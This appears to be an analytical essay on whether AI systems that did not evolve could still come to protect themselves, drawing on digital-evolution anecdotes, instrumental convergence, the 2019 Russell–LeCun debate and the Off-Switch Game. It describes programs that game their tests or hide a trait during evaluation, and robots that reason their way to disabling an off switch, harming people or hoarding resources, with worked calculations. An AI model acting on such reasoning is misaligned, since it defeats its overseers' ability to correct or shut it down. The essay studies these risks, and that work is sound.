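In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people will have to select AI by its outward behaviour, and again replies that dog breeders did the same. Selection by outward behaviour failed in one case from digital evolution, a field in which researchers let programs evolve inside a computer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this case among 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field.

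Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. His organisms copied themselves, and those that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. He wanted to keep this advantage out of the experiment. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. The system eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

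At first, replication rates stayed constant, as Ofria expected, but then they began to rise. He found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that they had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs and to replicate quickly everywhere else.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the main environment. Replication rates still rose, because the organisms began performing the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of appearing slow in the test, and could still use the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

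In their Philosophical Studies paper, Boudry and Friederich consider the possibility that an AI hides its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that this story is close to circular, because the AI must already be selfish to have a motive for hiding. But Ofria's organisms evolved a form of deception without having any motives, because the test differed from the rest of their environment and the trait it penalised was an advantage elsewhere.

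Ofria's organisms copied themselves, though, so unless he stopped it, faster replication spread outside the test without a breeder selecting for it. A chatbot that hides a trait during a safety test gains no comparable advantage unless something after the test, such as users' preferences, favours that trait.

A breeder in full control can also get something he did not want. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. In some experiments, it scored each candidate program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and the other candidates received perfect scores. The researchers noticed only because many perfect scores appeared at once, and they found the cause by inspecting the programs by hand.

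### What AI development selects

In Drexler's version of the premise, selection acts on AI but never rewards a system for its own persistence. Boudry quotes him as writing that "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures." One way to test this is to identify what varies at each level and what determines which variants last.

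| What varies | What determines which variants last | What tends to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters during training | Gradient descent on the loss or reward | Behaviour that scores well in training |
| Architectures, data and training methods | Developers comparing results and costs | Methods that produce capable models |
| Finished models | Companies, users and regulators | Models that people find useful or appealing |
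| Copies that spread unsupervised | Access to computers and efforts to remove the copies | Copying and avoiding removal |

The word "selection" only loosely describes how a model's parameters are trained. Gradient descent normally adjusts a single set of numbers, so there is no population in which some rivals survive and others die. As Drexler says, the loss has no term for persistence, but a score can still reward staying in operation during a task. Lehman and colleagues give the example of scoring a robot by how far it walks before it falls. Any design that falls early will score badly, so the score rewards self-protection even though nobody asked for it. Only experiments can show whether such a habit would extend from staying upright to avoiding a shutdown.

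Drexler's claim holds up well for architectures and training methods. A developer who keeps a method because it produces better code at lower cost is not selecting any particular model for its ability to persist.

His claim is hardest to defend for finished models. Companies withdraw some, keep others on sale and build successors on those that did well, and a model's behaviour affects which of these happens. Boudry relies on this himself in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he says that deceptive behaviour appears to lower a model's fitness because AI companies respond by retraining the model. Yet in *What Does AI Want?* he writes that once a language model is deployed, "nothing about its future propagation depends on how successfully it 'deceives' anyone". If companies retrain models they catch deceiving people, a model whose deception goes unnoticed avoids retraining, so its success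 does affect what happens to it.

Drexler could reply that companies select models for being useful, which is not the same as selecting them for trying to last. A popular kettle also stays in production, though it does not try to. Selection favours self-preservation if, of two equally useful models, the one that acts to keep itself in use has more successors.

Selection probably either has no effect on self-preservation in a coding assistant or works against it, since customers dislike software that resists removal. It could favour self-preservation in a chatbot sold as a companion. Suppose two versions are equally good company, but one pleads with users who try to cancel. If the pleading works, and the company keeps whichever version retains more subscribers, the pleading version spreads, even though nobody set out to build a chatbot that protects itself. The same could happen with models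 that are merely good at seeming useful, which Hendrycks lists among the traits that might spread. In such cases selection favours a behaviour, which could spread without any inner drive to survive.

### How much of the premise is true

The premise that AI systems are free of selection is false, unless it means only that they have no long history of copying themselves and competing without a breeder. In that narrower sense, it is true of the systems that companies sell today. That kind of history gave animals their fear of death, and even Müller and colleagues warn of it as something still to come for AI.

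To support a forecast about behaviour, the argument needs a claim between these two: that no process selects AI systems for protecting themselves, gathering resources or gaining power. How plausible this is depends on the trait. Few customers want software that fears being switched off, and developers try to remove signs of such behaviour when they find them. The claim is less plausible for gathering resources. Hendrycks expects corporations to want AIs that maximise profit, and a company that keeps whichever trading agent earns the most is selecting for the ability to acquire money, but not necessarily for knowing when to stop.

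The premise that AI did not evolve also has to be checked again as AI development changes. Zador and LeCun stated it in 2019 as a fact about how people built AI, and it would become false of any AI that spent many generations copying itself and varying without supervision. The non-evolution argument would then fail for that AI, even if its logic were sound. That would still not prove that the AI had the trait, because selection can also work against a trait, as it did when breeders made many dogs meek.

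## How can a trait have both an evolutionary history and a practical rationale?

"We avoid death because we evolved to" and "we avoid death because staying alive is useful" can both be true, though people often treat them as rival explanations. Biologists have had to sort out a similar confusion about animals.

The biologist Ernst Mayr, in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started flying south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers and considered them equally legitimate:

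- The warbler eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter.
- Its species has evolved genes that make it respond to the right signals. A screech owl nesting next to it lacks those genes and stays all year.
- The days had become short enough to make the bird ready to migrate.
- A mass of cold air passed over that day and set it off.

Mayr called the short days and the cold air proximate causes because they act on the individual bird. He called the lack of winter food and the bird's genes ultimate causes, which go back through thousands of generations of natural selection. He thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments if they had noticed that one side was discussing proximate causes and the other ultimate ones.

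In one of his examples, early writers explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. An experimenter then found that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpoles, which cannot live on land, makes their legs grow. Thyroid hormone explains how the legs grow, and the adaptation explains why tadpoles have a body that responds to the hormone this way. The experiment also triggered an evolved mechanism when it did the animal no good, much as skydiving can trigger terror in someone who trusts the parachute.

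In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the biological study of behaviour, divided the subject into four questions. For a fear of falling, the questions are what happens in the brain and body at the edge of a cliff, how the fear develops in childhood, how it helps survival, and how it evolved from earlier forms. Tinbergen's list is more helpful here than Mayr's division into proximate and ultimate causes, because Mayr counted both usefulness and history as ultimate causes. On Tinbergen's list, "it evolved" and "it is useful" answer separate questions, the first about history and the second about survival value.

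*The evolutionary significance of proximate causes* says Mayr's view that proximate and ultimate causes are not alternatives remains "valid and non-contentious", but criticises him for separating them too strictly. In a creature that plans, usefulness can also be a proximate cause. For example, a hiker may turn back from a ledge because she has worked out that a fall would end her trip. Mayr wrote that individuals can act purposefully, but historical processes such as natural selection cannot.

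### One explanation inside the other

A trait's practical rationale is usually part of its evolutionary explanation. Selection kept the fear of falling because it helped animals avoid falls, and animals that avoided falls left more offspring.

Selection favours only what is useful for reproduction. Most Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn because selection favoured one great breeding effort over a longer life. To know whether an evolved trait might appear in AI, we have to ask whether it is useful only for reproduction or for most other aims as well.

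One way to test whether an evolved trait also has a practical rationale is to consider a different aim and see whether the trait would still help. Mayr's examples of purposeful behaviour include an animal avoiding a predator and a male displaying to a female. A robot built to map a forest would do better if it avoided things that could destroy it, but it would gain nothing from a courtship display. Both behaviours evolved, so knowing that a behaviour evolved does not tell us whether it would help with other aims.

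The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), describes this kind of necessity as conditional, meaning that an agent with a certain goal must take certain steps, given its circumstances. He adds, "The more universal the circumstances, the more universal the necessity." The robot's need for caution also depends on its circumstances. If its owners send out fifty cheap robots and do not mind losing a few, caution may only slow the work down. Even where caution would help, the robot will not necessarily acquire it.

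### What happens when one cause is missing

The non-evolution argument takes natural selection away and concludes that the trait would go with it. Philosophers use a similar test to identify causes. In the version by David Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out, one event depends on another if it would not have happened without it. What the test reveals depends on how the causes combine:

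- Joint causes: each cause is necessary. A match needs both a strike and oxygen to light, so without either one there is no flame.
- Pre-emption: one cause acts and a backup does not. Two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. Without the first assassin, the second would have fired and the dictator would still have died.
- Overdetermination: two causes both act, and each would have been enough alone. Two vandals' rocks hit a window at the same moment. Without one rock, the other would still have broken the window.

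An overdetermined trait likewise has more than one origin, each sufficient to produce it. Taking natural selection away would remove a trait only if selection was necessary for it, as oxygen is for the flame, so a trait with another sufficient origin would remain.

Biologists can therefore show that selection caused a trait without showing that the trait needs selection. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that each vandal's throw is a cause of the broken window. Someone who knows about only one rock can correctly predict the damage, and a judge would not excuse its thrower because there was another rock. Some philosophers say instead that only the two throws together are the cause. On either view, the window would still have broken if one rock had been missing.

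The philosopher Martin Bunzl argued that overdetermination is impossible because without one of the rocks the window would have broken slightly differently, so each rock is necessary for the exact breakage that occurred. Schaffer replies that this standard counts too many things as causes. A hound baying in the distance presumably makes some tiny difference to exactly how a murder happens, but nobody would call it a cause of the murder.

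Still, Bunzl's argument draws attention to the difference between a trait's presence and its form. A machine might back away from a cliff edge without natural selection, but there is no reason to expect it to have a racing heart. The explanatory load of an origin is the share of a trait's presence or form that would disappear without that origin. Selection could have the full explanatory load for the racing heart and a much smaller one for backing away.

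### Why human self-preservation is a mixed case

None of the three patterns exactly fits self-preservation in humans. Pre-emption comes close when danger is sudden. Someone who jumps out of the way of a car moves before thinking, and without the reflex would have had to work out what to do, probably too late. People rely more on reasoning when danger is slow. Many take pills for high blood pressure every day without being terrified of it. In a burning building, fear and reasoning may each be enough to send someone to the exit, which looks like overdetermination.

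But the two rocks are independent of each other, whereas selection produced the fear because avoiding danger was useful. In *Overdetermination and Causal Connections*, Rubenstein discusses cases in which two sufficient causes are connected. In one, a white billiard ball hits a red one, which hits a black one. Each collision is enough to make the black ball move, but the first does so only through the second. Rubenstein says that the first cause "piggybacks" on the second, and does not count the case as overdetermination.

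The usefulness of staying alive shaped behaviour through natural selection. If that were the only way it could affect behaviour, there would be a strong argument that an AI, which did not evolve, would not try to preserve itself. Without natural selection, the usefulness of staying alive can affect behaviour only if there is some other way for it to do so.

Human traits can also have both a history and a rationale in another way, and a second example of Rubenstein's comes closer to it. A sniper fires, the noise startles another sniper into firing, and both bullets hit the victim at once. Although the first shot caused the second, the death is still overdetermined, because the first sniper's bullet also hit the victim. Similarly, the usefulness of staying alive affects people both through the fears they inherit and through their own reasoning about what they would lose by dying.

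But the comparison with the snipers is not exact either. Bernstein (2016), in *Overdetermination Underdetermined*, imagines a pair of "event scissors" that cut one cause out of a situation. We can cut out one vandal's throw and leave the other, but we cannot easily cut out a rock's particles and leave the rock. Natural selection built both our brains and our fears, so we cannot cut it out of our history and keep our ability to reason. An AI acquires its ability to reason through training, so the cut is possible in its case, at least if the training data do not pass on human fears.

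### What the problem fixes in sonar

Sonar is a simpler example, because nobody thinks a ship has instincts. Most bats and many ships locate objects by sending out sound and timing the echo:

distance = speed of sound × delay / 2

Sound travels to the object and back, so the distance to the object is the speed of sound times the echo's delay, divided by two. Sound travels about 340 metres a second in air, so if a bat hears an echo after a hundredth of a second, the object is about 1.7 metres away. In seawater, sound travels about 1,500 metres a second, so an echo after one second means the object is about 750 metres away. The same calculation applies to any creature or machine that uses this method.

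The size of the target also limits which wavelengths will work for both bats and ships, because an object much smaller than the wavelength of the sound returns only a weak echo. A bat call at 50,000 cycles a second has a wavelength of about 7 millimetres, which is short enough to detect many insects. A ship looking for a submarine can use much longer waves, which also carry further.

The equipment, by contrast, depends on history. Most bats that use echoes make their calls with the larynx, an organ that mammals already had. Dolphins make their clicks in their nasal passages, and ships use electrical devices.

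The argument that something lacks a trait because it did not evolve gives mixed results for bats and ships. Natural selection gave bats both a larynx and the ability to time echoes. Ships did not evolve, and they have no larynx, but their sonar also times echoes. We can tell the two features apart by asking what detecting objects with sound requires, which we can't learn from the history of bats.

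### Forced moves and good tricks

Bats and dolphins evolved echolocation separately. This is an example of convergent evolution, in which different lineages independently arrive at similar solutions. After ruling out inheritance from a common ancestor, biologists take convergence as a sign that the problem itself favours the solution.

Dennett explains how to tell the difference with an example about aliens. If we met intelligent aliens, we would not be surprised that they knew two and two make four, because arithmetic is correct. But we would be astonished if they wrote numbers with our symbols 1, 2 and 3. Countless other shapes would work equally well, so the match would have to come from some historical connection between us.

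Biologists reason the same way about bodies. The small bones in a mammal's ear correspond to some of the jaw bones of reptiles. Ear bones did not have to develop from those particular bones, so the match is evidence of common descent. A shared feature that any good solution would need is much weaker evidence.

In chess, a forced move is the only move that avoids disaster. Dennett uses the term in biology for the only acceptable solution to a problem. For example, living things must take in fresh materials because their complex molecules break down over time. A good trick is a solution that works very well but is not the only one. Eyes are a good trick for an animal that moves around in a well-lit, transparent medium, and they have evolved independently many times, but plants live without them.

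Dennett also distinguishes deep reasons, which come from physics, mathematics or logic, from shallow ones, which come from historical accident. It can be hard to tell which kind explains a trait. Humans probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, and having five on each hand looks like an accident. But Dennett admits that five might be a good number for some reason nobody has worked out yet.

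A forced move in chess is forced only for a player who wants to avoid losing. The rules do not require it, and as Dennett says, a player can always kick the table over and leave. Similarly, the methods animals use to stay alive are forced moves for an AI only if it has an aim that requires it to keep running.

### Would another optimiser find the same solution?

An obvious objection to using convergence this way is that the similarities between bats and dolphins might show only what selection tends to produce, since every known organism is a product of selection. They might show nothing about what gradient descent or a planning program would produce.

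The objection is weaker when we can work out why a solution is good. The formula for distance is correct whether a bat or an engineer uses it. Convergence can help us find such a solution, but the main evidence that it is good comes from physics.

Human inventions also help answer the objection. Engineers developed sonar to find submarines during the First World War, before biologists had shown that bats find their way by echoes. The engineers designed it deliberately, and its purpose had nothing to do with reproduction. Dennett argues more generally that organisms and human inventions belong to a single "Design Space", in which the same kinds of reasons apply to both. A critic can still reply that engineers themselves evolved, so sonar is not a completely independent test.

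The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom Dennett quotes, made a more general argument that anything that searches through the simplest possible computations will soon find arithmetic itself, not just something that resembles it. If he is right, this applies to many kinds of optimiser. But protecting oneself from shutdown is much more complicated than adding two numbers, so his argument gives little support for a similar conclusion about self-preservation.

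Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?*, looked for solutions in animal nervous systems that might also work in robots. Prescott concluded that jellyfish and their relatives appear to have evolved some good tricks for controlling behaviour, mostly without specialised mechanisms for choosing between actions. Engineers can build robots to test whether these tricks work in them too.

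Even a very good solution will not appear everywhere. Dennett notes that some lineages may be unable to evolve eyes because of how they have already evolved. He compares this to the QWERTY keyboard, which people still use although the original reason for its layout is gone. A training process may likewise fail to reach a solution that would work well, or may never involve the problem it solves.

We can learn only a limited amount about AI from the fact that nearly all animals protect themselves. Every animal's ancestors had to survive long enough to reproduce, and many animals inherited their ways of avoiding danger from common ancestors. The species that protect themselves are therefore not independent pieces of evidence about AI. Stronger evidence would have to come from what a particular AI is trying to do, whether staying in operation would help it do that, and whether its training could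 lead it to try to stay in operation.

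## How could a system with no survival instinct come to protect itself?

An agent can protect itself because it has worked out that its plan will fail if it stops running. This requires a goal, some ability to predict the results of its actions, and a way to affect whether it keeps running. Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell each derived self-protection from roughly these conditions, without assuming anything about the agent's ancestry.

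### Omohundro's chess robot

In a short talk on his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. He said he did not care what the goal was, or whether the system consisted of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess, and he gives the reasoning most fully in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot has a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so that outcome has very low utility. Actions that prevent the unplugging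 therefore score higher than actions that allow it, even though the robot places no value on its own existence. Because its utility function gives no weight to anyone else's existence either, Omohundro thinks it would kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarized the argument this way: a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off. This short version leaves out how likely the machine is to be unplugged and how much effort it would take to prevent that.

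Omohundro mentions evolution in his talk when he argues that advanced systems will come to behave like maximisers of expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, wasting time and fuel. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, so markets and natural selection both tend to remove them. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove them by examining itself. Natural selection is only one of several pressures towards rational behaviour, and he does not use it to explain why an AI with the goal of winning at chess would resist being unplugged.

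His claim that AI systems will make themselves fully rational is more doubtful. Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent has little to gain from removing all its inconsistencies if it does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit them. But the chess robot can guard its plug without being perfectly rational, because it only has to compare a future in which it plays chess with one in which it doesn't.

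### Bostrom's sand-counter

Bostrom turned Omohundro's idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He begins by agreeing with much of the non-evolution argument. He writes that an intelligent alien would have evolved, so we could expect it to have motives related to food, injury, predators or offspring. An AI need not care about any of these for their own sake. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

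Bostrom then argues that agents like the sand-counter have an instrumental reason to preserve themselves. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. He therefore expects many AIs to act to preserve themselves, even though they may have no inborn drive to survive. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He notes that most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

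The "self" that such an agent preserves need not be a particular machine. Software can copy itself, so an agent may lose little when one copy stops, provided that something else keeps pursuing the same final goals. Bostrom considers protecting final goals to be, in a sense, more fundamental than survival. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

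Bostrom claims that these reasons hold for a wide range of goals and situations. Gallow examines this claim using decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. Whether self-protection is worthwhile for a particular agent depends on how likely the possible outcomes are and how much the agent values them.

### The price of a cup of coffee

In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Russell argued that a machine's wish to preserve its existence follows logically from having a purpose. The wish "is not innate", and people do not build it in. In his example, a robot told only to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch.

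A small calculation shows how strong a robot's incentive to protect itself can be. Suppose the robot gets a payoff of 1 for delivering coffee, which takes *n* steps. At each step, there is a probability *p* that someone switches the robot off and the coffee never arrives. Before setting out, the robot can disable the switch, which reduces its payoff by *c*.

If it leaves the switch alone, it has to get through every step. The chance of getting through one step is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it disables the switch, it is sure to deliver the coffee but pays the cost, which leaves 1 − *c*. It therefore disables the switch when:

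1 − *c* > (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest cost worth paying is just under 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one per cent chance of shutdown at each step, the results are:

| Steps to the coffee | Chance of delivery if the robot leaves the switch alone | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The robot will leave the switch alone on a one-step errand if getting rid of it is even slightly inconvenient, but on a hundred-step errand it would give up more than half the value of the coffee to get rid of it. The robot is the same in both cases and has no more fear of death on the longer errand.

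The calculation uses only the value of the goal, the length of the task, the risk of shutdown and the effort needed to prevent it. It would give the same result for an evolved animal, a hand-written program or a trained network, provided that each could represent the off switch and act to prevent its use.

A robot has less reason to protect itself if another can take over its task. Suppose a second robot would finish the job nine times out of ten if someone switched off the first. Shutdown then lowers the chance of the job getting done by only a tenth as much, and on the hundred-step errand, the most the first robot should give up to avoid shutdown drops from 0.63 to about 0.06. Drexler observes that people can start a fresh instance of an AI, which could serve as such a backup. An agent that cares only about the task has little reason to mind a shutdown if its replacement will do the task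 just as well, but much more reason if the replacement will have a different goal.

The length of a task matters only within the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it considers the consequences of its choices. If a robot supplies an office with coffee for a year but considers only the cup it is carrying, it will behave like a robot on a short errand.

### When to stop acquiring resources

The same reasoning applies to resources. Omohundro's chess robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. So it has a reason to acquire both, and Omohundro thinks it would break into computers and rob banks if nothing in its goals counted against it.

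An agent also gains from acquiring another unit of a resource only if that unit adds more than it costs. Suppose the coffee robot can hire helpers, each with an even chance of delivering the coffee on its own. With *r* helpers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5ʳ. The first helper adds 0.5 to the chance of success, and each additional helper adds half as much as the one before. If a helper costs 0.05, on a scale where delivering the coffee is worth 1, the robot stops at four helpers, because the fourth adds about 0.06 and a fifth would add only about 0.03.

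If the price of a helper falls fifty-fold, to 0.001, the robot stops at nine, only about twice as many as before, because it can use only so much help to get one cup of coffee. But if a robot wants as many cups as possible, each new helper may bring in as many cups as the last, and the robot will keep hiring until the price rises or there is nobody left to hire.

Even an agent with a modest goal always has a use for more resources if it gives up nothing to get them. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing by checking and has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

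Bostrom also argues that an AI could have reason to hoard resources without the human motives for doing so, which are largely status, mates and influence. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that an AI with no social rivals would be content with a modest amount, because with advanced technology an agent could turn matter and energy into something useful for almost any goal. For example, it could use self-copying space probes to gather resources across much of the universe with little more effort than building the first probe.

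Bostrom's reply shows that an agent can have a reason to accumulate resources without caring about status. But how much it would accumulate depends heavily on how few resources his imagined probes would require. He accepts that acquiring more resources may often not be worth the effort for agents without such technology, and that the same may hold for agents with equally powerful competitors.

### The 2019 exchange

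When Russell debated Zador and LeCun online in 2019, he described his coffee example as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. The robot's only reward in this version, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, comes from the coffee. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot will necessarily press the button, however small the chance that the human would switch it off.

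Russell had set *c* to zero in the formula. Any risk of shutdown then makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ less than 1, so disabling the human is always the better choice. He called this "a simple mathematical observation", and he was right about his own model. The replies from LeCun and Zador are best read as claims that the numbers would be different for real robots.

LeCun replies that the robot's self-preservation ends with the delivery. This is correct, because the number of steps left, *n*, is then zero, and (1 − *p*)⁰ is 1 whatever the risk, so the robot gains nothing by protecting itself. But this applies only after the coffee has arrived, and a robot with a standing order to fetch coffee always has another delivery to make.

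LeCun thought only a very stupid designer would leave out such safeguards. They would raise *c*, the penalty for disabling the switch. If the penalty is at least as large as the value of the coffee, the robot will never disable the switch, so LeCun is right that a term in the objective can be enough. A smaller penalty may work only on short errands. In the table, a penalty of 0.3 would protect the switch on an errand of ten steps but not on one of a hundred.

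The penalty also has to cover every way of preventing a shutdown. If it applies only to cutting the wire, the robot can still lock the door. Richard Mallah, another participant, similarly objected that there are too many caveats to add them all to an objective, and that commercial pressure pushes people to sell AI before making it safe enough.

LeCun also proposed adding new terms later, which would let designers correct a penalty that turned out to be too narrow. But Omohundro and Bostrom's point about protecting goals applies here too. A robot that cares only about coffee has much the same reason to resist an engineer who is about to change its objective as one who is about to switch it off, since either could keep it from getting the coffee. The designers would therefore need the robot to accept the correction while it still had the old objective.

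LeCun's second machine, built to neutralise a rogue one, would make it riskier for a robot to resist shutdown, and Zador added that people might retaliate against a robot that attacked them. An attempt to disable the switch could therefore fail. Suppose it succeeds with probability *q*, and the only consequence of failure is that the robot doesn't get the coffee. The attempt is then worthwhile only if *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the robot's chance of getting the coffee if it leaves people alone. That chance is 90 per cent on the ten-step errand and 37 per cent on the hundred-step errand, so an attempt with an 80 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only on the longer one.

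Zador argued that killing people is an unlikely solution because an all-powerful robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is "also one of the things we are trying to avoid". Zador's objection works well against the idea of a killer robot, since an agent that weighs the downsides of each method will usually prefer an easy, quiet one to a war. But an easier method lowers *c*, which makes the robot more likely to prevent the shutdown in some way.

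LeCun made one further claim that the formula does not capture, that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones.

Russell's most concrete reply to the charge of stupidity concerned Facebook, LeCun's employer at the time. LeCun had cited Facebook as an example of people correcting an objective, since it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, and that it had put this objective into a system connected to billions of people. Competent engineers did choose a bad objective for a powerful system, as Russell said, but they were also able to change it, as LeCun said. The example does not show what would happen with a system that could plan to prevent the change.

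Summarizing what remained in dispute, Bengio said it was unclear whether people could make a machine's objective match human values, though he thought it reasonable to believe they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, whereas Russell was unwilling to take even that risk when human existence was at stake. He also worried that one greedy or foolish person could release a dangerous AI even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one.

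LeCun disputed parts of this summary. He said that societies have long used laws to shape the objectives of corporations, and he compared his defensive machines to police with authority only over other AIs. When Bengio suggested that a superior AI might foil attempts to set its objective, LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful systems to set that objective.

### The Off-Switch Game

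Bengio said he liked Russell's approach to the problem, which is to make the machine uncertain about its objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, worked this out mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Like Omohundro, they start from the view that the incentive for self-preservation "is not caused by a built-in instinct". They propose changing the robot's objective and how certain the robot is about it.

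The game has a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but does not know exactly what that is. It has some action in mind, worth an unknown amount *U* to her, and it has three options:

- Act at once, bypassing the human, for a result worth *U*.
- Switch itself off, for a result worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for a result worth *U*, or switches the robot off, for a result worth 0.

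Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the human would like coffee (*U* = 1) and a 20 per cent chance that it would make her ill (*U* = −2). Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the robot waits, and the human knows which case she is in, accepts the coffee when it is good for her and presses the switch when it is not, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working.

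The coffee calculation gave the opposite result because it treated shutdown as a random event. The robot learns nothing from a random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, about whether making the coffee was a good idea. In the Off-Switch Game, the human presses the switch because the action would be bad for her, and the robot's goal is to avoid such actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, the robot never does better by bypassing her. If the robot is also unsure whether the action is good or bad, waiting for her decision is strictly better than its other options.

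The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether or not she would like the coffee. In the example, waiting is now worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × *e*, or 0.8 − 1.2*e*. This is better than acting at once only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that she would like the coffee, it will bypass her unless she is wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time. If it is completely sure, it will bypass her if there is any chance that she will make a mistake.

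Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. When the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve, they find that its incentive to wait is:

(variance of *U* × responsiveness of the human) − (size of the expected value of *U* × chance of a correction)

The variance measures the robot's uncertainty. Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is, on average, to allow an action when its value to her rises slightly. A correction is a choice that goes against the robot's best guess. The robot defers when it is unsure and the human's choices reflect what is good for her, but it stops deferring when it is confident and expects her to overrule it for poor reasons.

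Sometimes we would want a system to prevent people from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the child a big red off switch. But by the same reasoning, a robot that wrongly believed it knew best would bypass a competent adult.

Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is not much use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces the value it can produce, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. But the robot's incentive to wait shrinks towards zero as it becomes certain. In Scientific American, Russell therefore proposes letting the machine learn about human values, but says that it may never become completely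 certain of them.

In later work, whether the robot leaves its off switch alone still depends on how rational the human is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem and notes that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates a preference and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate what she values. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. The paper warns against building AI on models that don't account for their own uncertainty.

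The original game also lasts only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, use that source to learn what she wants, and only then decide whether to act.

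## How many systems does that reasoning cover?

Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell showed how a machine with no survival instinct could have a reason to protect itself. Some writers go further and predict that nearly every advanced AI will act on that reason. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims that an artificial superintelligence would like to survive "even if it has no innate self-preservation instinct", and that a wish not to share the universe's resources will appear in "just about any intelligence with a sufficiently sophisticated understanding of its environment". These predictions treat a reason for a trait as proof that the trait will be present, which is the opposite mistake to concluding that an AI will lack a trait because it did not evolve.

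Gallow distinguishes between something being useful to have and being worth pursuing, which the word "incentive" blurs together. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. Staying in operation could likewise be useful to an AI without being worth pursuing. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

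### What has to be true of the system

An AI will work out that it should protect itself, and then do so, only if it meets five conditions:

- It acts on a goal. A program that can explain why a robot would guard its plug is not itself guarding anything.
- The goal reaches far enough ahead. The AI must still have something to achieve after the moment when someone might switch it off, so a goal that ends with the present task gives it no reason to keep running afterwards.
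- It represents shutdown. Its picture of the world includes the possibility that someone switches it off, and what would follow.
- It can affect shutdown. At least one action open to it makes shutdown less likely.
- The cost is worth paying, as in the coffee calculation.

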